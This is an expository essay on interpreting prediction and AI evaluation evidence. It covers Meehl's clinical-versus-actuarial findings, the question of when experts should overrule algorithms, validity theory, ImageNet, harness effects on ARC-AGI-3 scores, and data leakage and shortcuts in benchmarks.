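The number of ties depends on what counts as a substantial difference. Grove and colleagues set the threshold at roughly nine or ten percentage points, although Recht gives it as about five. Some of the ties could therefore hide a useful advantage for one side. Other analyses of the same studies put the formulas' share of wins between 33% and 47%, and the experts' between 6% and 16%. The gap remained when the experts were more experienced, and it widened when the information included an interview. A smaller 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical method, 10% favoured the clinicians, and the rest were about equal.

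Formulas often do no better than experts, but they seldom do much worse. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discussed the reasons in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In one study they cite, psychologists had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two was right 70% of the time. The 29 psychologists averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer varies with tiredness or with the last case he saw. Clinicians also often never find out whether their predictions came true, so they have little chance to learn which facts matter.

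### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. In his example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, because he has gone on 90% of past Fridays. But this week he has broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should overrule the table and put the chance near zero.

The professor's broken leg is a reason to set the record aside. The table was accurate, but it covered only Fridays when he could walk. People already know enough about broken legs to change the prediction without statistics on his cinema visits with one.

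Experts often defend their judgement by saying that they notice exceptions a formula misses. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that they sometimes do, but found that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct. They cited a study of progressive brain damage in which a formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Given the same data, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced ones 58%. When the clinicians were also shown the formula's answers, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, so both would have done better to copy the formula every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overruled the formula less often, but nobody had yet tested this properly.

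### When overruling pays

A clinician who is good at spotting a program's errors can still make the results worse by overruling it. The hospital's letter-sorting program sorts about 920 of every 1,000 letters correctly. It has only two answers, so a nurse who overrules it gives the other one. If every error counts the same, overruling it improves the results only when the program is wrong about more than half of the letters she changes.

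Suppose she changes 60 answers and the program was wrong about 24 of them. That 40% error rate is five times the program's usual 8%, so she is clearly picking out answers that are more likely to be wrong. But she has corrected 24 answers and replaced 36 correct ones with wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 92% to 90.8%. If she changes only the 20 answers she is surest about, and is right about 15, accuracy rises to 93%.

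The threshold changes when one error is worse than the other. Let L be the harm of leaving an urgent letter in the routine pile and C the harm of treating a routine letter as urgent. Moving a letter to the urgent pile reduces expected harm if the chance that it is urgent exceeds C/(C + L). If L is 19 times C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and a nurse who is right about 24 of the 60 letters she moves, or 40%, is right far more often than she needs to be. But the hospital could give the program the same threshold, so it should compare her with the program after making that change.

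Meehl's result therefore supports a fairly strict rule. People should follow the predictor with the better record unless they can name a fact that it did not use, and have good grounds to think that this fact makes it wrong often enough for a change to pay. For a common sort of exception, those grounds should be a count. For a rare one they have to come from knowledge that people have tested elsewhere, as with the broken leg. (A later section puts the strength of an argument and the strength of a record into one calculation.)

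A feeling that this patient is different does not meet the standard by itself. If a clinician said he was surer this time, Meehl's answer was to find out how often he was right when he said so. In the hospital, the nurse would have to write down each change and her reason for it before anyone knew the right answer. Senior nurses would then label the letters without seeing what she or the program had decided. They would count her successes separately for each reason, because she might be right about handwriting but wrong about patients who sound frightened.

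This takes more cases than one might expect. If she is right about 35 of 60 changes, her success rate is 58%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 71%, so she may still be doing harm. In other settings, the decision makes it impossible to observe the outcome. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have come back for his trial.

### Recht's objection

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the comparison favoured statistical rules from the start. Meehl judged rules and experts by their average success, and a rule built from past averages is almost bound to do well by that standard.

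He supports this with a standard argument from decision theory. Suppose we have N people. Let x stand for the recorded facts about a person, n_x for the number of people with those facts, and q_x for the share of them whose outcome is 1 (say, keeping to parole) and not 0. Let S(p, y) be the score for predicting p when the outcome is y. People with identical facts must get identical predictions, so the average score is

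S_avg = Σₓ (n_x/N) [q_x S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p(x), 0)].

Each group contributes a separate term, which depends on the people in the group only through q_x. So under any scoring rule, the best prediction for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group.

If 80 of 100 prisoners with identical files will keep to their parole, predicting success for all of them gives 80 correct answers. A psychiatrist who has only the files, and predicts on a hunch that 20 of the men will fail, will on average be right about 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. Some scoring rules apply to probabilities instead. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. If a fraction q of the group succeeds and each prisoner is given the same probability p of success, the average score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p²,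 which is lowest when p = q, here 80%. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that once people have agreed on the metric, it determines the best way to predict.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that an individual delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending merely because 80% of similar delinquents do. He argued that the delinquent either will or will not reoffend, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. That may be true, but a psychiatrist with 100 identical files does not know the causes. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out that if every patient really were unique, doctors would have no basis for their judgement either, since they rely on what happened to earlier patients.

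Recht's derivation makes Meehl's result less surprising, but Recht goes too far in saying that it holds "almost by definition". The mathematics concerns the best possible rule for a given set of facts, and researchers never have that rule. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2²¹ combinations, about 2.1 million, and he had only 1,000 men on whom to compare his method with the psychiatrists. He could not look up the success rate for each combination, so he assumed that every factor counted equally and added them up. No theorem guarantees that such a shortcut will predict better than a psychiatrist, who might have weighed the factors better. Researchers still had to discover, by studying people's predictions, that simple formulas are so rarely much worse.

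Recht is more persuasive about the limits of the result. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers and facts that could be made machine-readable. He thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions and never wanted to abolish clinicians. More facts are machine-readable now because language models can process a doctor's written notes, so a predictor can take into account a broken leg mentioned in them.

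The scoring can also leave out something that matters. Recht says that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no actuarial score includes, and that the people affected care more about their own outcome than the average. This is a weak objection to statistical prediction, because a patient who cares only about her own survival still wants the forecast that is most often right for people like her. It is a stronger objection to letting a prediction settle a decision. A judge who releases a mother because her children need her may agree entirely with the formula about her chance of reoffending. The judge has to defend the value placed on the children's welfare, but does not have to predict reoffending better than the formula.

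Recht also worries that experts who defer to formulas for years will lose their skill and become worse at noticing the rare case in which they should intervene.

### Overruling AI systems

Recent experiments have repeated the old comparison with AI systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half, chosen at random, could also consult the language model GPT-4 and accept or reject its answers. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

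Those doctors would probably have scored higher by submitting the model's answers. But the researchers had written the instructions for GPT-4's solo attempt with some care, while the doctors wrote their own, so the doctors may have seen worse answers. The doctors also had no patient to examine, so they had little chance of noticing something the written case left out. The 16-point gap describes an outdated system, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

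In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first released as a working paper in 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied real decisions by American bail judges, who receive an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Cases reach the judges more or less at random, which let the researchers compare judges and estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

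*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah, proposes a test that a hospital or court could use to find out in advance where its experts can add something. The test starts from groups like Recht's, made up of cases the algorithm cannot tell apart, and checks whether the experts' opinions still help predict the outcomes. Suppose the sorting program treats 100 letters as identical and 20 of them are urgent. If a nurse picks out 30, and 15 of those are urgent, the rate is 50% among the letters she picked and about 7% among the rest. She must be using information the program does not, so the hospital can add her opinion to the prediction for letters of that kind. In the paper's experiment with chest X-rays, the algorithms often beat the radiologists on average, but the radiologists' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30%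 of patients.

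## What has to be assumed to get from a test score to a claim

A nurse and a program can be compared just by counting their correct answers, but interpreting the counts requires assumptions. In 1955, a year after his book on prediction, Meehl and Lee Cronbach published *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, an early contribution to *validity theory*, the study of what must be true before anyone can draw a conclusion from a test score. Suppose a job applicant solves 40 of 60 number puzzles, and an employer concludes that she is intelligent and will therefore do the job well. The employer has assumed that the puzzles measure intelligence and that the job requires it, and the score is not evidence for either assumption.

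Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity theory to AI. They follow Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, who treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. On this view, nobody can call a test valid without saying what for. The sorting program's 92% may be a good basis for predicting how it would do on the rest of last year's letters and a poor basis for saying that it can judge how ill patients are. The method has four steps:

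1. State the intended claim exactly, including the systems, tasks and conditions it covers.
2. List its *validity conditions*, the assumptions that must hold for the claim to follow from the score.
3. Look for evidence for and against each condition. This can come from further tests, from other studies or from knowledge of the subject.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

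Many claims share the same intermediate steps, so Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five common inferences, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would score about the same on the whole population behind the test | The test cases are independent of the system; they are a random sample from one population; there are enough of them |
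| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant tests | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores under one scoring rule are informative about scores under others |
| Conceptualization | It performs this well at the task itself, such as classifying images | The test problem captures the essentials of the task; the cases cover its range; the scoring rule reflects success |
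| Predictability | No system could do better than the best one so far | The systems are varied enough and have enough data; the data include the relevant facts |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects benefits and harms; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful side effects |

An ambitious claim needs several of these inferences in turn.

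### From the sample to the population

Statisticians understand generalization well. Let f be the program, and let the test contain n cases, each with an input xᵢ (a letter) and a correct label yᵢ (urgent or routine). A *loss function* ℓ sets the penalty for each answer, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *empirical error* is the average penalty on the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

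The program got 80 of 1,000 letters wrong, so its empirical error is 0.08 and its measured accuracy is 1 − 0.08, or 92%. The *expected error* is the average penalty over the whole population:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X and Y are the input and label of a randomly chosen case. With this simple penalty, expected accuracy is 1 − R(f).

If the three conditions for generalization hold, the empirical error approaches the expected error as the test grows, by the law of large numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of test examples. For n = 1,000 and t = 0.043, this bound is about 5%. So whatever the program's expected error, a test of this size will rarely miss it by more than 4.3 percentage points.

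Independence can fail even if the developers never trained the program on the test letters. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions of the program, all with an expected accuracy of 92% and with unrelated errors. It tests them all on the same 1,000 letters and advertises the best score. By luck alone, that score will be about 93.6% on average. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a weaker form of independence may be enough if the test is larger. Random sampling is harder to check, because no calculation on the test data can show directly that the cases are a random sample. People have to judge this from how the testers collected them.

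### ImageNet and progress in classifying images

In the ImageNet Challenge, programs had to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories and were allowed five guesses. The lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this as evidence of progress in image classification in general. Drawing that conclusion from the scores requires generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization.

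Generalization was in doubt because researchers had used the same test pictures for years and kept the methods that did well on them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues therefore made a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. As Freiesleben and Zezulka report, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two collections of pictures. Years of tuning to the old pictures would not easily explain it, since the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate programs, which had had more opportunity for such tuning. If the differences were responsible, even researchers who set out to sample from the same population did not quite succeed, and an exact accuracy figure may apply only to a very narrow population.

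The evidence on extrapolation is similar. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 programs trained on ImageNet on other sets of pictures, and the programs ranked in almost exactly the same order. In 2026 Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt trained six well-known methods on ImageNot, a collection made as an alternative to ImageNet. Each improvement on ImageNet came with a similar improvement on ImageNot. But accuracy itself often falls a long way on new collections, and small distortions of a picture can reduce it sharply.

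Conceptualization has more obvious weaknesses. The organisers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder, so the categories are not a balanced selection of what people see. About a fifth of the pictures have more than one reasonable label, but only one label counts. Given a picture of a miniature schnauzer in a street, a program gets no credit for answering with two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. When experts listed all the correct labels for each picture, the differences between programs became smaller.

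Programs that did better on ImageNet also tend to be better at other image-classification tasks, but ImageNet doesn't show that the best program of 2015 misclassified 3.57% of images in general. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reproducing a result from reproducing the wider conclusion that researchers drew from it. With ImageNet, researchers reproduced the conclusion about which programs were better, but not the accuracy figures.

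A ranking is enough for someone who wants to know whether research is advancing. It is much less useful to a hospital, which can tell from it which of two programs is better but not whether the better one makes few enough mistakes.

### From "these models failed" to "this is unpredictable"

Negative claims also depend on assumptions, as a contest in sociology shows. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Competitors tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their household had faced material hardship in the past year. They submitted 160 models, which used methods ranging from conventional statistics to various kinds of machine learning.

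The organisers scored each model by how far it improved on simply guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. A score of 0.23 means the best model's squared error was 77% of that from guessing the average, so its typical error was only about 12% smaller (√0.77 ≈ 0.88). For lay-offs it was about 1.5% smaller.

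The models' poor scores do not by themselves show that people's lives are inherently unpredictable. Generalization is not the main obstacle to that conclusion, since the final outcomes came from a round of the survey that was not yet public. Chance did affect which model won, and the best model for grades changed more than half the time when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data. But the ranking matters little when every model did badly.

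Extrapolation is less secure, because failure here need not mean failure for "life outcomes" as a whole. Other studies have also found reoffending, death and long-term unemployment hard to predict, but a 2025 study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. The survey also concentrated on births to unmarried parents in large cities, whose families were poorer than average and faced more uncertainty, and fifteen is a turbulent age.

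Predictability then needs an argument about why the models failed. Let X be the facts in the survey and Z everything else that anyone could have known when making the prediction. Write f(X) for a model's prediction, f*(X) for the best possible prediction from the survey, and g(X, Z) for the best possible prediction from all the facts. The mean squared error then has three parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f*(X) − f(X))²] + E[(g(X, Z) − f*(X))²] + E[(Y − g(X, Z))²].

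The terms on the right stand for the weakness of the method, the lack of relevant facts, and what nobody could have predicted. The contest measured only their total. Anyone who calls the outcomes inherently unpredictable has to show that the weak method and missing facts account for little of that total.

The variety of the 160 models is some evidence that the method did not cause the poor predictions. Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complex ones, which may mean that the survey contained little more useful information. But the survey had 12,942 variables for 4,242 families, about three times as many variables as families, so complex methods may have had too few families to learn from.

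Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for missing facts by interviewing 40 of the families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers were too coarse or wrongly recorded, and the survey also left out relevant facts. One girl did better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered. Other causes, such as events after the last survey interview, could not have been in the data. The interviews show that useful facts were missing, but not how much they would have improved the predictions, because it is easier to explain a surprising result afterwards than to know beforehand which facts will matter.

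Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept the narrower claim that, with the data normally available, people can predict many life outcomes better than chance but not well, especially for young and marginalised groups. This is still a useful warning to a government agency that plans to allocate help based on such predictions.

### From a score to a decision

Even a correct claim about performance does not settle what anyone should do. The hospital may be right that its program sorts 92% of letters correctly and still be wrong to use it. A rule such as "see routine patients within three months and urgent ones within two weeks" has to reflect the harm each kind of error does, and it has to be fair. The program was right about 95% of typed letters but only 65% of handwritten ones, so if older doctors write by hand more often, their patients' letters will be missorted more often.

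The condition about side effects is easy to overlook. Using a rule can change the cases it is applied to. If family doctors discover that the words "chest pain" put a letter in the urgent pile, some will mention chest pain whenever they want a quick appointment. The program may sort last year's letters as accurately as before, but the urgent pile will fill with patients who could have waited.

The decision also affects how much evidence the claim needs. People who wrongly conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable may give up useful ways of directing help, while people who wrongly conclude that they are predictable may waste public money and harm the families they hoped to help. Which mistake is worse depends partly on values, so it can't be determined from the scores alone.

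### Which system the score belongs to

A claim about a model also assumes that the system tested is the one the claim describes. A language model needs a *harness*, software that gives it tasks, memory and tools. The score measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness can change it a great deal.

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, the system scores 1%. A total score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a system completed every level using about 26% more actions than the human baseline each time, or that it failed many levels outright.

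On 3 September 2026 the foundation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before acting:

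| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the setting is held constant, the Adapter adds about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. EconoTimes (2026) still gave the 62.7% and 99.9% figures in late October.

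The harness also affects how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Scores vary by 45 points across the effort settings with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Adapter, partly because the Adapter scores are already close to 100%.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness then discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. It also cut off the oldest part of the history when the history grew too long, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

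This doesn't make every harness acceptable. In an early test with Duke University, researchers built one by hand for a game they knew, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it. On an unfamiliar game it scored 0%, so most of the success came from what the researchers had put into the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He admits that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons unequal, and wants testers to report the settings and the cost.

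Which figure to use depends on the claim. The 62.7% figure suits comparisons of models under one simple, shared interface. The Adapter's results are more informative for a customer who will have OpenAI's features switched on. Neither figure supports a comparison across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

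Extrapolation from these games is also uncertain. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while the company's Fable-class models reached roughly 20%. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of similar games. When one of those games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. So we can't assume that rankings will be as stable elsewhere as they were with ImageNet. As for conceptualization, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

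### What a higher score means

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that testers need an explicit theory of what it means to be capable at a task. They say that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on such a theory, usually without stating it.

Most AI tests rely on *classical test theory*, which psychologists developed for people. It treats the observed result φ as a true score θ plus random error ε, so that φ = θ + ε. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability, so testers can simply average over the questions. Jo and Wilson think this fits language models badly, because their performance also shifts systematically with the setup. They write the result on question i as

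φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ,

where s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words, and g(c) the effect of the context. A longer test reduces the random error. But it leaves any shift that all the questions share, so it can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value. If a harness lowers a model's score by 36 points, testing it on ten times as many games will not make up the difference.

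Wording can have the same effect if one team writes all the questions in one style. The hospital mostly avoids this problem, because a random sample of real letters also samples the ways doctors write.

The same answers mean something different under other theories. *Item response theory* accounts for the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model that gets 73% of questions right has an ability of about 1 if their difficulty is 0, but about 3 if their difficulty is 2. *Cognitive diagnostic models* divide ability into separate skills. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a pupil has to know both addition and subtraction, though she may also guess the answer or make a slip. In *Bayesian network skill models*, some skills also depend on others.

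Jo and Wilson applied these four theories to seven small, freely available language models on eight tasks, such as finding rhymes and spotting sarcasm. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the language models in the same order. One language model was equally accurate at sarcasm and at sorting words into categories, but item response theory gave it a lower ability for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Estimates of particular skills differed more between theories. For example, all the language models did badly at recommending films. The diagnostic model attributed this to poor social reasoning, while the network model could attribute part of it to a lack of knowledge about the world, and so gave much higher marks for social reasoning based on the same answers.

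The experiment also used 20 different wordings of each question. Average accuracy across them sometimes differed from accuracy on the original wording by as much as 15 percentage points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On one task, the smaller of two related models beat the larger one on the original wording but lost to it on average across the new ones. Two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, showed mostly smaller shifts, up to about 8 points for film recommendations. Far better models have since replaced all of these, so the exact figures are out of date, but Astra's results show that the setup can still matter a great deal.

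The experiment does not show which theory is right, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that it does. They ask testers to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. The card matters most for claims about skills, where the choice of theory made the biggest difference.

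Some people would rather not make claims about general abilities. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) advises companies to test a model on the job it will do. A Canadian court held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. A general benchmark would probably not have predicted this mistake, but the airline could have tested whether the chatbot described the company's policies correctly.

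This is good advice for an airline or a hospital with one job to fill. It is less practical for a developer whose model people use for thousands of different jobs, because the developer cannot test them all. The developer needs scores that are informative about many tasks at once, and so needs some theory of how the tasks are related.

### Whether measurement still has special authority

If interpreting any score requires theory, a sceptic may ask why anyone should trust a measurement more than an argument. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) strengthens this worry. Benchmark designers have to decide what counts as evidence of an ability, and developers then build systems that score well on the benchmark. Over time, the paper argues, researchers come to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards. Higher scores then appear to confirm the designers' theory even if it was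 wrong.

Something like this did happen with ImageNet, which for years stood for image classification as a whole. But researchers also found its weaknesses by measurement. They collected new pictures to test whether the rankings depended on the old ones, and added more labels to check whether the scoring rule had distorted the results. Jo and Wilson changed the wording of the questions, and ARC Prize changed the harness. Each of these tests could have come out differently. If the programs had ranked very differently on Recht's new pictures, the claim of progress would have been in serious doubt.

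The best way to answer the sceptic is therefore to state the assumptions behind a score and test many of them one at a time. Each new test makes assumptions of its own, but they need not be the same ones. A new set of pictures can show whether success depended on the old ones, even if both sets use the same doubtful labels. Different people can then check the labels without changing the pictures. Confidence in a claim grows when tests with different weaknesses support it.

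Some assumptions are harder to test. Whether sorting letters into two piles captures what doctors mean by "triage" depends partly on the meaning of the word. The hospital's labels also come from senior nurses, so the 92% score measures agreement with them. If the nurses often overlook early signs of sepsis, a program that copies them will still get a perfect score. To discover this, the hospital would have to follow up what happened to the patients, and somebody would first need a reason to suspect the labels. Measurement is therefore most authoritative on generalization and less so on conceptualization, where we have to rely more on argument.

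Kalaitzidis also wants benchmarks to distinguish systems that have the right internal mechanism from those that get the same results another way. This is too much to ask for a claim about reliability, since patients benefit from a correctly sorted letter however the program sorted it, but it is more reasonable for a claim about understanding. He too is willing to let a measurement decide between theories, since he says people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks turn out to predict behaviour in new conditions just as well.

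An argument can have the same kind of authority if people can test its premises separately. To discredit a score, a critic has to give a reason to doubt a particular assumption behind it, not just point out that it has assumptions. For example, a nurse might suspect that the supplier picked the version of its program that scored best on the hospital's 1,000 letters. The hospital can check by testing the program on 300 letters from its archive that the supplier has never seen, which would measure the program's accuracy on the archive to within about three percentage points.

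## High scores that have another cause

Testing the program on 300 unseen letters would expose a supplier that had picked its luckiest version, but it would miss other faults. Suppose the hospital's clerks used to put a red stamp on any letter that a doctor wanted to see the same day, before scanning the letters into the archive. A program could reach 92% largely by finding the stamp. The count would be correct, and a test on 100,000 archived letters would only narrow the interval around 92%, because those letters carry the stamp too. Next winter the program will have to sort letters before any clerk has stamped them, and it will do much worse. Someone could discover this in an afternoon by asking how the letters got into the archive, and confirm it by covering the stamps and running the test again.

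### Leakage

The stamp is a case of *leakage*, in which information about the answers reaches a system in a way it would not in real use. For *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for reviews in which scientists had checked machine-learning research in their own field for errors. They found 22, from 17 fields, and all reported leakage. The errors affected 294 papers in total.

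This figure is not an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan went looking for reviews that had found problems. They consider it a lower bound, since most reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. They distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- *Training and test data overlap* (four types). Researchers may have no separate test set, process all the data before dividing them, use the test data to choose which facts the model will consider, or leave copies of the same case on both sides.
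- *The model uses facts it should not have* (one type). One study predicted high blood pressure from facts that included whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- *The test cases come from the wrong population* (three types). They may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or be an unrepresentative selection. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

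Statistical checks cannot determine whether a model's use of a fact is legitimate, because that depends on the task. A doctor seeing a new patient cannot use a prescription that nobody has written yet, but a researcher filling gaps in old records can use the prescriptions already in them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore leave this judgement to people who know the subject. They also propose a 21-question form on which researchers must argue, for each type of leakage, that it does not affect their results.

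Their own case study concerns civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, the older statistical method that the pneumonia researchers chose. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all of these papers. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They write in the 2022 version of their article that they could not have caught any of these errors just by reading the papers.

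### Forecasting events that have already happened

Leakage is especially hard to avoid when researchers test how well language models forecast. The cleanest test is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years, so researchers often use a *backtest*, in which they ask the model to forecast as of a past date and score it on what has happened since.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how the choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already "no". A model given the date of the test can work this out without any information about her health.

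Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. In a third set, which researchers had generated from news articles, even weak classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no answers right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A leak of 3.8% could easily change the order of two good forecasters, though it would not make a bad one look excellent. Testers can prevent such leaks by using only questions for which they could have verified every possible answer by the test date. "Will the Queen live to be 97?" would pass in 2025, because she would have turned 97 in 2023.

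Leakage can come from other sources even when the questions are good. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Many test questions also come from websites where people publish forecasts. A model that copies these forecasts can match human performance without being able to forecast.

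A model may also have learned the outcome in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that cleaning the test data does not help then, because the information is in the model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model that reads a 2021 US Federal Reserve statement and predicts rising inflation. The model may have inferred this from the statement or learned it from 2022 commentary in its training text. One check is to give the model only the date. If it still gets the outcome right more often than a suitable baseline, it probably did not need the statement. But a year has too few quarters for this check to show whether a model remembers individual ones.

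In late 2026, claims that AI forecasters equal the best people therefore need support from live tests. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 its best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records (lower scores are better). The institute estimated from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. A live result that confirmed this would be much stronger evidence than another backtest.

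### Snow behind the wolves

A system can also score well by using a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test data but has little to do with the task. The standard example is a program that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately built the program to be bad, for an experiment described in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They trained it on 20 pictures, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. People often tell the story as if the researchers had discovered the fault by accident.

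The researchers then showed the model's answers for ten new pictures to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. The model was right about eight and wrong about the other two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted it. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three did.

The experiment shows how much a program's errors can reveal. Before seeing any explanation, 12 of the students suspected the snow, presumably because it could explain both errors. They could have tested their suspicion with more pictures of huskies in snow, whereas a thousand more pictures like those in the training set would have made the program look better. The experiment is weak evidence of how often real systems take shortcuts, and image classifiers have improved enormously since.

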